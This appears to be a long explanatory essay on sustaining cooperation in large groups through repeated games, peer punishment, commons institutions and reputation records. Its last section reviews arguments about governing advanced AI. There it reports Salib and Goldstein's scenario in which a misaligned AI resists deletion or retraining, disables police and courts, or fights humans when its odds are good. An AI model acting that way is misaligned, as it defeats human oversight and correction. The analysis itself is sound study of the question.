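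For example, suppose that 1,000 people play the public goods game, and that each round somebody publishes the contributions of ten people chosen at random. A defection then has only a 1 percent chance of affecting the evidence. On a scale where the game's lowest payoff is 0 and its highest is 1, contributing costs a player 0.38 per round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss from future punishment is at most 0.09, whatever punishments the group threatens, so nobody contributes. With the same discount factor and number of inspections, the same is true of any group larger than about 234.

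The mathematics comes from differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to limit how much published data reveals about any one person. It restricts how much a change in one person's entry can alter the probability of any published result. Pai and colleagues observe that noisy evidence about a large group often meets this standard without anyone intending it, and that the noise then hides defectors too. They give the example of an industry in which firms see only a market price that also depends on random demand. As the number of firms grows, each firm's output affects the price less, and the firms end up behaving nearly as they would if they played the game only once.

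The theorem holds the players' patience fixed while the group grows, but more patient players might do better, and some groups get better information as they grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow for this by letting group size, patience and information vary together. They assume that chance affects each player's action independently, as in the example of accidental failures. They measure the public evidence by its channel capacity, C, the most it can reveal about what all the players did. In a group of N players, cooperation is impossible when C/N is much smaller than 1 − δ.

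Whether a large group can cooperate therefore depends on what kind of evidence it has. Fishers who see only the total catch, or firms that see only a market price, get no more information when new members join. To cooperate, they need an expected relationship whose length grows at least in proportion to their number. A platform that publishes a separate rating for every seller, as eBay does, produces more information with each new member, so its size is not in itself an obstacle. The number of people who can gain by cheating also matters more than the number who take part. In a market with a thousand buyers and one seller, where only the seller can gain by cheating, only the seller needs to be watched.

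The theorem also has a near converse. Telling everyone each round what a few randomly selected players did can sustain cooperation if information per player is large enough relative to 1 − δ, with an allowance that grows only with the logarithm of N. But the punishment has to fall on the player who defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if all the players are rewarded or punished together, as in a price war, patience must grow almost exponentially with group size, as it did in the example with 1,000 players.

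It isn't obvious how a group could punish one member of a public goods game without fines, since stopping contributions hurts everybody. An example in the paper's appendix suggests that the punished member could keep contributing while the others contribute less often. The member accepts this because refusing would lead to something worse. In practice, large groups usually have more direct means of punishment. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organises more than 7,000 producers, can search a rule-breaker's sugar shack and impound the syrup. But the government backs this cartel, so it doesn't show that groups relying on tacit cooperation can punish members in the same way.

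A few members who never cooperate can also spoil cooperation among the rest. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, study anonymous groups in which some players may always take the same action. If nobody knows the exact number of such players, one extra defection looks much like the presence of one more habitual defector. A group that responded strongly to it would usually be reacting to bad luck, but if the group didn't respond, everyone else would be free to defect. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) proved a similar result, under a further condition, for groups that are not anonymous and can reward and punish particular members.

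Individual records don't help much if the players control them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) considers people who keep meeting new partners and choose which parts of their own record to show, so a defector can leave out a bad report. The paper proves that people who stay in the population long enough will almost always defect in every equilibrium, whereas a long future usually makes cooperation easier to sustain. This suggests that a reputation system should not let its members edit their own histories.

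### Temporary price wars

Edward Green and Robert Porter gave the best-known reply to the problem of false alarms in 1984. In their model, firms restrict output to keep prices high but can see only the market price, which also depends on demand. If the price falls below a trigger level, all of them produce at the competitive level for a fixed number of periods and then resume cooperation. No firm cheats in equilibrium, but price wars still occur because demand is sometimes low. The firms have to fight these wars even though they know that nobody cheated, because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

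Porter applied the idea to the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. The weekly data from 1880 to 1886 show periods of high prices interrupted by price wars, after which cooperation resumed. This is good evidence that a cartel can survive price wars, but the committee had only a few members.

A large group that cooperates this way may spend most of its time not cooperating. If the 100 players with a 1 percent error rate have a discount factor of 0.99, they can sustain cooperation by ignoring up to three missing contributions in a round and stopping for 85 rounds whenever there are more. A stoppage would follow about 54 rounds of cooperation on average, so they would cooperate only 39 percent of the time. Shorter stoppages would not deter defection. With the discount factor fixed, adding players eventually makes any such scheme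 fail. Pai and colleagues apply their theorem to Green and Porter's own market, among other cases.

Reacting faster does not always help either. With perfect monitoring, a shorter round means a higher discount factor, which is why the petrol stations' prospects looked so good. But when evidence builds up gradually, a shorter round also contains less of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky connect their result on collective punishment to a 2007 theorem by Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz. In that theorem's model, even two firms cannot collude through shared punishments if they observe each other through constant random noise and can change their actions very quickly. Shorter rounds make the firms more patient, but the loss of evidence matters more.

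### Ratings, turn-taking and networks

Other replies start from better-designed monitoring. In *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, Naghizadeh and Liu (2016) consider firms that could all protect themselves better if each disclosed its security breaches. Disclosure damages a firm's reputation and drives away customers, so firms that interact only once disclose nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain full disclosure if an outside body publishes imperfect ratings of their honesty, or if the firms report their suspicions of one another on a shared platform. The proof holds the number of firms fixed while patience increases, so it doesn't establish how many firms could sustain disclosure at a given level of patience. However, because each firm is rated, the amount of evidence can grow with the group.

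van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2013), in *Designing Efficient Resource Sharing For Impatient Players Using Limited Monitoring*, reach a more surprising result with only two public signals, "good" and "bad". Their players share something that is useful to one person at a time and much less valuable if several use it at once. The efficient arrangement is to take turns, and they show that players can sustain it without being extremely patient. They also calculate the discount factor required. This is a real exception to the idea that cooperation always needs rich information, but it depends on a resource that is best used by one person at a time. It also doesn't escape the limit on very large groups if accidents strike the players independently, because two signals carry at most one bit of information between them.

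Benso's (2025) *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* covers groups in which each player sees only what its neighbours do and can send messages only to them. The folk theorem holds for every such game if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. A ring meets this condition, but a star doesn't, because removing the hub cuts the other players off from each other. The condition matters because a player who is the only link between two parts of the group could hide a defection from one of them, or invent one. If there is always a second route, honest messages can bypass a player who lies.

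When a player defects in Benso's construction, its neighbours pass on its name and the date of the defection, together with random numbers that authenticate each message. Once everyone knows the name, the group punishes the defector and then rewards those who followed the rules. Players who catch a neighbour lying can report that too. Benso shows that no central observer is necessary, which is a serious objection to Olson's claim that nobody in a large group notices when a member stops contributing.

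But the theorem assumes that neighbours see each other's actions perfectly, that messages are free and that only one player deviates at a time. The protocol is also slow. If the largest loop in the network has n players, it runs for (n − 3)(2n − 3) rounds, which is 119 rounds for a ring of ten and 19,109 for a ring of 100. Even at a discount factor of 0.999, a loss 19,109 rounds away has almost no effect on a player's decision today. A faster protocol may exist, but this one shows only that extremely patient players could cooperate.

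### A known last round

All of these arguments assume that there may always be another round. If players know which round is the last, they have reason to defect in it, and therefore in every round before it, however many players there are and however well they can observe each other. The logic is hard to fault, but it requires every player to be selfish, to expect the others to be selfish, and to follow the reasoning through every round, and few people start out behaving that way.

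*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2018) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that subjects start defecting earlier in the game as they gain experience. The process is slow, and most laboratory sessions end long before it could finish. Mao, Dworkin, Suri and Watts (2017) therefore ran a much longer experiment, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The typical round of first defection moved earlier for about a week and then held steady. Roughly 40 percent of the subjects were what the researchers called resilient cooperators, who refused to defect earlier even when refusing cost them money.

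The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how such people can delay the process. Suppose that some partners never defect first and the rest plan to defect from the third-last round on. If A defects from the fourth-last round on, it earns 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 against either kind of partner. If A waits until the last round, it earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14 against a committed cooperator and 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5 against the other kind. Waiting is better if more than a third of partners are committed. The earlier the others plan to defect, the smaller this share needs to be, because defecting before them would lose A more rounds of cooperation with committed partners.

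A minority of committed cooperators can thus give selfish players a reason to wait. This helps much less in a large group where one defection ends everyone's cooperation. If 40 percent of people are committed, the chance that A's partners are all committed is 6 percent with three partners and about one in 4,000 with nine.

### When defection brings a lasting advantage

The trigger strategy also assumes that the others can push a defector's payoff back down. Sometimes they can't. A company that breaks an agreement may win customers who never return, and a state that breaks one may end up with weapons that its rivals can't match. In the two-player dilemma, suppose that a defector gets 5 at once and then x in every later round, even though the other side retaliates. Cooperation is at least as good for a would-be defector when

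δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − x).

If retaliation works fully, x is 1 and the threshold is the usual 0.5. It rises to 0.67 when x is 2 and to 0.8 when x is 2.5. When x reaches 3, the threshold is 1, and no amount of patience sustains cooperation, because the defector is as well off in every later round as it would have been under cooperation. Above 3, patience makes defection more attractive, because a patient player puts more weight on the defector's advantage in later rounds.

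A permanent advantage can defeat deterrence even when it is uncertain. If defecting gives a player equal chances of 5 and 1 per round forever, the average is 3 and deterrence fails. A temporary advantage is less dangerous, since a defector who gets 4 per round for ten rounds and then 1 can still be deterred at a discount factor of about 0.91. So in a race to develop a powerful technology, the ordinary theory of repeated games applies if the losers can catch up. If they can't, the race is close to a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, and better monitoring would help only if it allowed the others to stop the defector before the advantage became permanent.

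### Contributions and cartels in the laboratory

In public goods experiments without punishment, cooperation usually starts at a moderate level and then mostly disappears. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, examined why. They first asked 140 subjects how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others in a group of four. About 55 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, and 23 percent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. The subjects then played ten rounds in groups that changed every round, and average contributions fell by more than half.

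Most conditional cooperators wanted to give slightly less than the others did, and Fischbacher and Gächter found that this would cause a decline even without free riders. If everyone gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 80 percent of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions fall to 1.3 tokens by the tenth round. The experiment shows that goodwill alone doesn't sustain contributions when people can respond to a free rider only by giving less themselves. It doesn't test the folk theorem, because the groups changed every round and nobody could use a trigger strategy against a particular defector.

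Large groups don't always do worse in these experiments. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite one by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 subjects in groups of 10, 40 and 100, in which larger groups contributed more. Another, by Nosenzo and colleagues, found that moving from four players to eight raised contributions when each token returned little to its giver and lowered them when it returned more. But Olson's argument concerned cases in which the giver's share shrinks as the group grows, and many such experiments keep the return to the giver fixed. Each token then produces more for a larger group as a whole, which could well make people more generous.

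Firms have less reason to be generous to each other, and the number of firms seems to matter more. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Huck, Normann and Oechssler had subjects act as firms choosing how much to produce in markets of two, three, four or five. Two firms sometimes colluded. Three produced about as much as they would in the equilibrium of a game played only once. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced so much that prices came close to cost.

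The four large petrol chains in Perth managed to cooperate, so four firms are not always too many. They had years to settle on a routine and no known final round. Martínez-Martínez and Normann point out that most earlier experiments on group size had a fixed number of rounds, which makes collusion harder for a group of any size. Their own experiment removed that difficulty and kept the required patience constant, yet groups of four still lost nearly all their cooperation within a minute. But the subjects never learned who had defected, while every chain in Perth could look up which rivals had cut prices.

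## The case that large groups need institutions

Repeated interaction fails to sustain cooperation in large groups mainly because members often can't tell who defected and because they can't punish one person without hurting everyone else. Supporters of institutions argue that a standing body can deal with both problems by keeping a separate record for each member and taking money, goods or membership away from one member while the rest go on cooperating.

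In the earlier example of 1,000 players and ten inspections a round, nobody contributed because the future cooperation at stake was worth too little. A court can threaten a loss from outside the game, such as a fine. Contributing costs each player almost 20 tokens, so with a 1 percent chance of inspection the fine would have to be about 2,000 tokens, which is everything a player receives in 100 rounds. If the group hired enough inspectors to check half its members every round, a fine of 40 tokens would be enough. A larger group needs more inspectors, but it also has more people to share their cost.

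### A state or the users

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign must enforce agreements, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". The ecologist Garrett Hardin applied similar reasoning to natural resources in his 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else. The herders therefore keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought the remedy was private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and he later wrote that a crowded world would need a Leviathan.

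The political scientist Elinor Ostrom agreed that people can ruin a shared resource, but in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she argued that the users can often run the institution themselves. One of her reasons was that a distant authority may punish the wrong people. In her example, a herder gains 1 by overgrazing, whatever the other herder does, and the authority fines overgrazers 2. If the authority judges correctly 75 percent of the time, an overgrazer expects to pay 1.5 and an honest herder 0.5. The difference of 1 equals the gain from overgrazing, so a less accurate authority would not deter it. The herders may judge more accurately because they see each other's animals every day.

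### Experiments with punishment

Users can enforce their own rules only if they are willing to punish each other. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this with 112 students, who played the same four-player public goods game as the German experiment described earlier. Every subject played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, subjects saw what the others had contributed and could assign them points, each of which cut the recipient's earnings for that round by 10 percent. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4 and ten points cost 30. Some subjects stayed in the same group, while others joined a new group of four every round. Contributions were displayed in random order, so nobody could follow one person's record.

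Everyone knew which round was last, so by the backward reasoning described earlier, selfish players would never pay to punish and nobody would contribute.

| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New groups each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

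Contributions jumped as soon as subjects could punish each other and fell as soon as they no longer could. In the last punishment round, 82.5 percent of subjects in fixed groups contributed everything. In these groups, people who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points. At that rate, punishment would cut the earnings of someone who kept all 20 tokens while the others gave theirs from 44 tokens to about 14, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders, which would explain why subjects punished people they were very unlikely to meet again.

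### Second-order free riding

Second-order free riding, in which each member leaves the cost of punishing to the others, gets worse as the group grows.

Suppose that each token spent on punishment takes 3 from the defector, the usual rate in later experiments, and that the pot multiplies contributions by 1.6 whatever the size of the group. To make it worthwhile for a defector to contribute 20 tokens, a lone punisher has to threaten a fine larger than what the defector would lose, on net, by contributing.

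| Group size | Net cost of contributing 20 tokens | Tokens the punisher must spend | Punisher's gain per round if the defector contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 16.8 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 7 | 0.32 |

In a group of four that stays together, even a selfish member might punish a defector if nobody else did. In a group of 100, the defector would have to contribute for 22 rounds before the punisher recovered the cost. Anger may still move some people to punish, as it seems to have done in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but a large group would be relying on a motive unrelated to its members' interests.

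Anger can also lead people to punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In some cities, subjects punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, as harshly as they punished free riders. This antisocial punishment was most common in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh and least common in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 29 to 90 percent of the endowment and were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment. In some of those cities, punishment didn't raise cooperation.

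Revenge seems to be part of the explanation, because subjects punished cooperators more after being punished themselves in the previous round. When Nikiforakis gave subjects an explicit chance to strike back at their punishers, contributions declined towards zero about as fast as without punishment. Raihani and Bshary (2019) add in their review, *Punishment*, that people often punish to improve their own position relative to others. Confusion also increases antisocial punishment. In *The cost of noise*, spending on it was more than twice as high in the noisiest treatment as in the control groups.

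Herrmann and colleagues also found more antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. If weak institutions cause antisocial punishment, peer punishment works worst where people most need a substitute for courts. But these are correlations across 16 groups of students, so the causes are uncertain. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports an experiment in which making cooperation more common increased antisocial punishment.

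Punishment can also enforce a harmful rule. In one treatment reported in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, contributions left the group as a whole worse off. Subjects gave 3.4 units per round when they could punish each other and 0.7 when they couldn't.

### Choosing to live under sanctions

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people avoid groups that allow peer punishment, as its unreliability might suggest. Their experiment had 84 people in seven populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, everyone chose between a group that allowed members to reward and punish each other and a group that didn't, then played a public goods game with the others who had made the same choice.

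At first only 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions, and before the fifth round its members earned 37 tokens per round, compared with 43 for the others. By the last round, 93 percent had chosen it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Only about 22 percent of the high contributors bore the cost of punishing others, but that was enough to keep contributions high.

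*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. The result met all the study's criteria for success at every laboratory except Oxford and Warsaw, where the gain in earnings was too small to rule out chance. In Oxford, only 64 percent chose the group with sanctions in the last round. The early reluctance to join that group did not reappear. A majority at every laboratory chose it in the first round, although the lead was often too small to rule out chance. Its members again earned less at the start.

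These results are good evidence that people will accept sanctions once they can compare the outcomes. But in the experiment, participants could move freely between groups, and the group with sanctions already existed. People who share a pasture or an atmosphere usually cannot leave the defectors behind, and they have to build the institution first.

### A pasture that lasted and a fishery that didn't

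Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has shared its high summer pastures for centuries. The anthropologist Robert Netting documented the arrangement, and Ostrom drew on it, among other cases, for her eight design principles for long-lived commons.

Her first principle is that everyone should know who may use the resource. In 1483 the villagers founded an association to manage the pastures, and outsiders who bought land in Törbel did not automatically gain the right to use them. The second principle is that the rules should suit local conditions. A rule of 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows up the mountain than they could feed through the winter. Winter feed came largely from a family's own meadows, so neighbours could judge for themselves how many cows each family could send. Families also owed maintenance work in proportion to the number of cows they sent.

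Ostrom's third principle is that the people affected by the rules should be able to change them. Törbel's cattle owners met every year to discuss policy and elect officials. The fourth principle is that the users, or someone accountable to them, should do the monitoring. The villagers already counted the cows to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese, and a local official fined anyone who exceeded the limit. The official kept half of each fine, and so had a private reason to do a job that everyone else would have preferred to leave to others.

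The fifth principle is that penalties should start low and rise with repeated or serious offences. Ostrom was surprised by how small the fines were in the commons she studied, often a fraction of what a rule-breaker could gain. She thought that most users were willing to follow the rules as long as they could see that others did too, so a small fine served mainly to remind an offender of the rules and reassure everyone else. That explanation is plausible for neighbours who share a pasture for life, but it gives much less reason to trust small fines among strangers.

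The sixth principle is cheap and quick settlement of disputes. In the best-known example, farmers in Valencia, Spain, have for centuries taken irrigation disputes to a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. The seventh is that governments should let users make their own rules. The eighth is that large systems should consist of small units inside larger ones. Valencia's farmers, for example, manage their own canals and share the court.

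Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, is one of the failures Ostrom describes. Its fishers hauled large nets onto the beach and took turns at the best positions. This shared the fish fairly, but the villagers did not limit the number of nets. If there are 30 nets, the owner of one gets one turn in 30. Adding a second net gives that owner two turns in 31, nearly double the original share, and everyone else's turns come less often. As fish prices rose, the number of nets multiplied until many were largely redundant. A government rule prohibited new nets, but villagers with political connections persuaded officials not to enforce it. Mawelle had rules that suited the beach and users who knew each other well, but it lacked Ostrom's first principle.

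In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies of commons and found that they broadly supported Ostrom's principles. The evidence is still strongest for settled communities. Each of Ostrom's own cases involved 50 to 15,000 people in a single country, most of whom depended heavily on the resource and expected their children to use it too.

### A judge without police

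Traders who rarely meet the same partner twice can't watch each other as the villagers of Törbel did. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model of how a private judge could keep such traders honest without the power to seize goods or imprison anyone. They had in mind the medieval fairs of Champagne and the law merchant, the body of commercial custom that traders used across Europe.

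Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge a small fee to learn whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. If the partner then cheats, a trader who paid the fee can bring a claim, and the judge orders the partner to pay damages. If the partner refuses, the judge records the unpaid judgment and tells anyone who asks. Traders have a reason to pay the fee, because without it they can't bring a claim, and a partner who knows this will cheat them.

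Suppose that each deal is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that the fee is 0.2 and that damages are 3. A cheat who pays ends up with 5 − 3 = 2 before the fee, which is less than the 3 from an honest deal. A cheat who refuses saves 3 but earns 1 instead of 2.8 in every later deal, because nobody will cooperate. Paying is better when

1.8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3,

so δ must be at least 0.625. Two partners who dealt only with each other needed 0.5 under the grim trigger. The judge therefore lets strangers cooperate with only a little more patience, and the number of traders doesn't enter the calculation. Milgrom, North and Weingast also considered a judge who demands bribes, and showed that the prospect of future fees can keep the judge honest.

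It is doubtful that the fairs worked this way. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the counts of Champagne and other public authorities ran the main courts and could use force. The model still shows that a judge could do without force, but the fairs are poor evidence that traders relied on such a judge.

### What a record should contain

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, study strangers who have no judge but can look up a few of a partner's past actions. They assume that a small share of the population follows fixed habits regardless of self-interest, as is likely in any large group. Under this assumption, several earlier explanations of how strangers cooperate fail, and the content of the record matters a great deal.

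Suppose first that the record shows whether Bob cooperated or defected in earlier deals, but not what his partners did. With the usual payoffs, Alice gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and only 1 by defecting on a defector, and either defection leaves the same mark on her record. If that mark harms her enough to deter her from defecting on cooperators, it is more than enough to deter her from defecting on defectors. People with bad records are therefore treated at least as well as people with good ones, so habitual defectors do better than cooperators. Heller and Mohlin prove that, under mild conditions, permanent defection is the only stable outcome with payoffs like these, however many past actions people can look up.

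A record of disputes fails too. If outsiders learn only that a deal went wrong, the victim gets the same mark as the cheat. A lone defector gains 2 and loses 3 each time a later partner retaliates, so deterrence requires an average of about two-thirds of a retaliation per defection. Since both parties carry the mark, each failed deal leads to about 4/3 more failed deals, and defection spreads. With these payoffs, even a full account of what both sides did isn't enough, because people who punish defectors get records that lead others to defect on them.

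The record that works shows only how people treated partners who cooperated with them. Defecting on a defector then doesn't appear on the record, so people are willing to do it. Heller and Mohlin show that this kind of record can support cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma they consider. The judge in the law merchant model produces a similar record, since he records an unpaid judgment only after establishing who cheated whom.

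In the earlier result from the economist Harry Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, very long-lived players almost never cooperate if they control their own records. Players who can delete their latest entry can always go back to yesterday's record, so their prospects never get worse. They will cooperate only if a new good entry would improve their prospects by more than they lose by cooperating. Once a better record would no longer help them, they defect from then on. If people stay in the population for a very long time, either most of them reach that point or the good entries were never worth earning.

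Shorter memberships can support some cooperation when people gain more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector, as they do with the payoffs used here. In Pei's construction, established members defect against everyone. Newcomers still cooperate with them because they hope to enjoy the same privilege later. If people stay too long, there are so many established members that the privilege loses its value.

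Pei's motivating example is review sites, where restaurants sometimes bribe customers to delete complaints. He cites a finding that only 0.07 percent of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found that far more buyers were dissatisfied. An independent record keeper prevents these deletions, as long as it is harder to bribe than the customers.

### Neighbours or police

Even with good records, somebody has to punish offenders. Under community enforcement, ordinary members do it, usually by refusing to cooperate with the offender. Under specialised enforcement, members support people whose job is to punish, such as police or judges.

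In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) had 100 volunteers play a game in groups of five. Players could contribute €0.50 to a pot that the experimenters multiplied by 3.1, or stay out and receive a guaranteed €0.40. They also had one or both of two ways to punish each other: paying €0.50 to fine an individual €1 after seeing the contributions, or paying a €0.50 tax in advance for "police", which fined each defector €1 for every taxpayer. After ten rounds, the fines also applied to people who contributed but didn't pay for punishment.

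Where police were the only option, players rarely paid the tax until they risked a fine for not paying it. Most then paid, and cooperation rose. Where players could also punish each other individually, a majority paid for police in 87.5 percent of the final ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared.

Stability was expensive. Where police were the only option, average earnings fell by about a third after the change, to roughly €0.51 per round, barely better than staying out. Full cooperation without any punishment would have paid €1.05. Traulsen and colleagues made the police expensive so they could test whether people would choose a stable arrangement over a more profitable one. They compare the result with Hobbes's view that a central authority exists to prevent the worst for everyone. Police may cost much less per person in a large society, where many people share the expense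 of each patrol.

Police, too, may prefer not to do their job. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky modelled enforcers who can impose direct losses on offenders but need an incentive to do so. The community provides it by withdrawing cooperation from enforcers who fail to punish. If enforcers can do enough damage, the best arrangement is for them alone to punish an ordinary offender, once, while ordinary members keep cooperating. If ordinary members also stopped cooperating after every offence, the enforcers would have less future cooperation to lose and so less reason to punish. If enforcers can do little damage, the community should punish offenders as well.

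In the model, the public guards the guards, at least when it can see what they do. Community enforcement can remain useful in a society with police because a few enforcers are much easier to hold to account than a thousand people.

### Founding an institution

The most serious objection is that creating an institution is a social dilemma too. The political scientist Robert Bates argued in 1988 that a new set of rules benefits everyone whether or not they helped create it, so selfish people would leave the work to others. If they could overcome that problem, they presumably wouldn't have needed the institution.

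But the second problem can be much easier than the first. Suppose 100 people would each gain 12 tokens per round from full cooperation, and could get it by hiring an inspector for 200 tokens per round, or 2 each. If they can benefit without paying, each has a reason to refuse. But if the contract takes effect only when all 100 have signed, anyone who refuses gives up 10 tokens per round. Nobody gains by refusing, so the dilemma becomes a coordination problem. Requiring every signature does let a single member demand a special payment. If the contract needs only 90 signatures, no single member can block it, but up to ten people may benefit without paying.

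Ostrom found a real case of this in the West Basin near Los Angeles, where cities and companies were pumping so much groundwater that seawater began to enter the wells. The users first formed an association and shared the cost of studies. They then negotiated cuts that would take effect only once the holders of most of the water rights had signed. Each step cost little compared with what it might save, and nobody had to cut back alone. But they negotiated during a lawsuit, and a state court later enforced the settlement, so they solved their founding problem partly by relying on an institution that already existed.

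That seems to be the best reply to Bates. People can found institutions without first becoming unselfish, particularly if a few large parties account for most of the problem, each party can make its promise conditional on the others' promises, and a court can enforce them. Parties with no common court must start with an agreement that is worth keeping even without a court to enforce it. Törbel had centuries of practice, so its example is little help to a group that must get its rules right the first time.

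### Requirements for an effective institution

Whether a state or the users run it, an institution has to be able to do four things:

- It must identify the actor. A defector who can return under a new name loses nothing when the old name goes on a blacklist. In a unit of its online course, Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, the foundation applies this to AI agents, for which reliable IDs would make reputation systems more workable.
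- It must observe the act well enough to distinguish a defection from an accident or a justified punishment.
- It must impose a loss larger than the gain, after allowing for its own errors. If defection gains 2, and the institution fines 80 percent of defectors and 10 percent of cooperators by mistake, the fine has to exceed 2/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 2.9. The first penalty can be smaller if repeated offences lead to expulsion.
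- It must act in time. At a discount factor of 0.9, a fine that arrives ten rounds late has to be nearly three times as large to have the same effect. If the defector has gained a permanent advantage by then, the institution may no longer be able to collect it.

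## The case that existing law and markets can govern advanced AI

Courts and regulators already identify, watch and sanction companies, which aren't human and often pursue goals the public doesn't share. Several writers expect similar arrangements to work for AI systems with goals of their own, including misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what people want. They disagree about how much the law would have to change. The economist Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think existing institutions can cope with little change. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think institutions can cope only if AIs gain the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue.

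### Law, competition and slow change

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, Hanson compared the arrival of intelligent robots to having to move to a foreign country. A sensible emigrant would look for a place with work and little crime, and would care much less about what the inhabitants value. Hanson argued that if robots get what they want mainly through voluntary exchange, people needn't care much what robots want. Robots may eventually become so capable that people have no skills to sell them. People would then be like retirees living abroad on their savings, and they would be safe as long as the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans.

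Hanson also expects competing companies to build many AIs, each working for a particular owner from the start. People already plot coups against each other, and he sees no special reason to expect AIs to unite in a coup. Critics point to horses, which lost out to a species that coordinates better. Hanson replies that horses didn't create humans and put each of them to work for a particular horse. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* adds that an agent that is a small player among many has an interest in preserving the rules that let it use the others' work.

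Barnett argues that even powerful agents usually do better within the law than by fighting, because fighting is wasteful. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suppose that a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and that each side would be equally likely to win the rest. Each side can then expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 percent.

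The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the argument. If the AIs had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 72 percent from a war and humans could expect 8. Both sides would still prefer some peaceful division, but it would have to give the AIs at least 72 percent. If they owned only 10 percent under existing law, they would do better by fighting, or by threatening to. The cost of war gives both sides a reason to settle, but not necessarily on the terms of present property law.

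Barnett accepts that AIs will eventually coordinate better than people can. He expects this ability to grow gradually and vary between AIs, so people should see power concentrating early enough to respond. He also expects people to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, so humans would never have to defeat a perfectly united group of AIs. But gradual growth may give less warning than this suggests. A coalition that needs good odds before it acts will behave well until it has them, even if its abilities have been improving slowly for years.

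Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) relies on a different kind of gradual change. It distinguishes how quickly laboratories improve AI from how quickly organisations put it to use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give regulators, courts and insurers time to adapt. On this view humans remain in charge throughout, so the question of what AIs gain from obeying the law hardly arises.

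Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions that the whole economy will change within a few years, but it offers less protection against harm from AI systems that few organisations have adopted. Salib and Goldstein note that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic judged its model Mythos too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An attacker could use such a system against hospitals and banks that hadn't adopted it.

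### Why present law might lead to conflict

Salib and Goldstein focus on moderately powerful AIs, which people can't reliably control but which couldn't be sure of winning a fight. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can't achieve its own goals if the company deletes or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the courts would side with the owner, so the AI also has a reason to disable them.

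Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player and all AIs as another. To attack means to deprive the other side permanently of the ability to pursue its goals, whether by shutting down the AIs or by overthrowing the humans. The payoffs are as follows, with the AIs' first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
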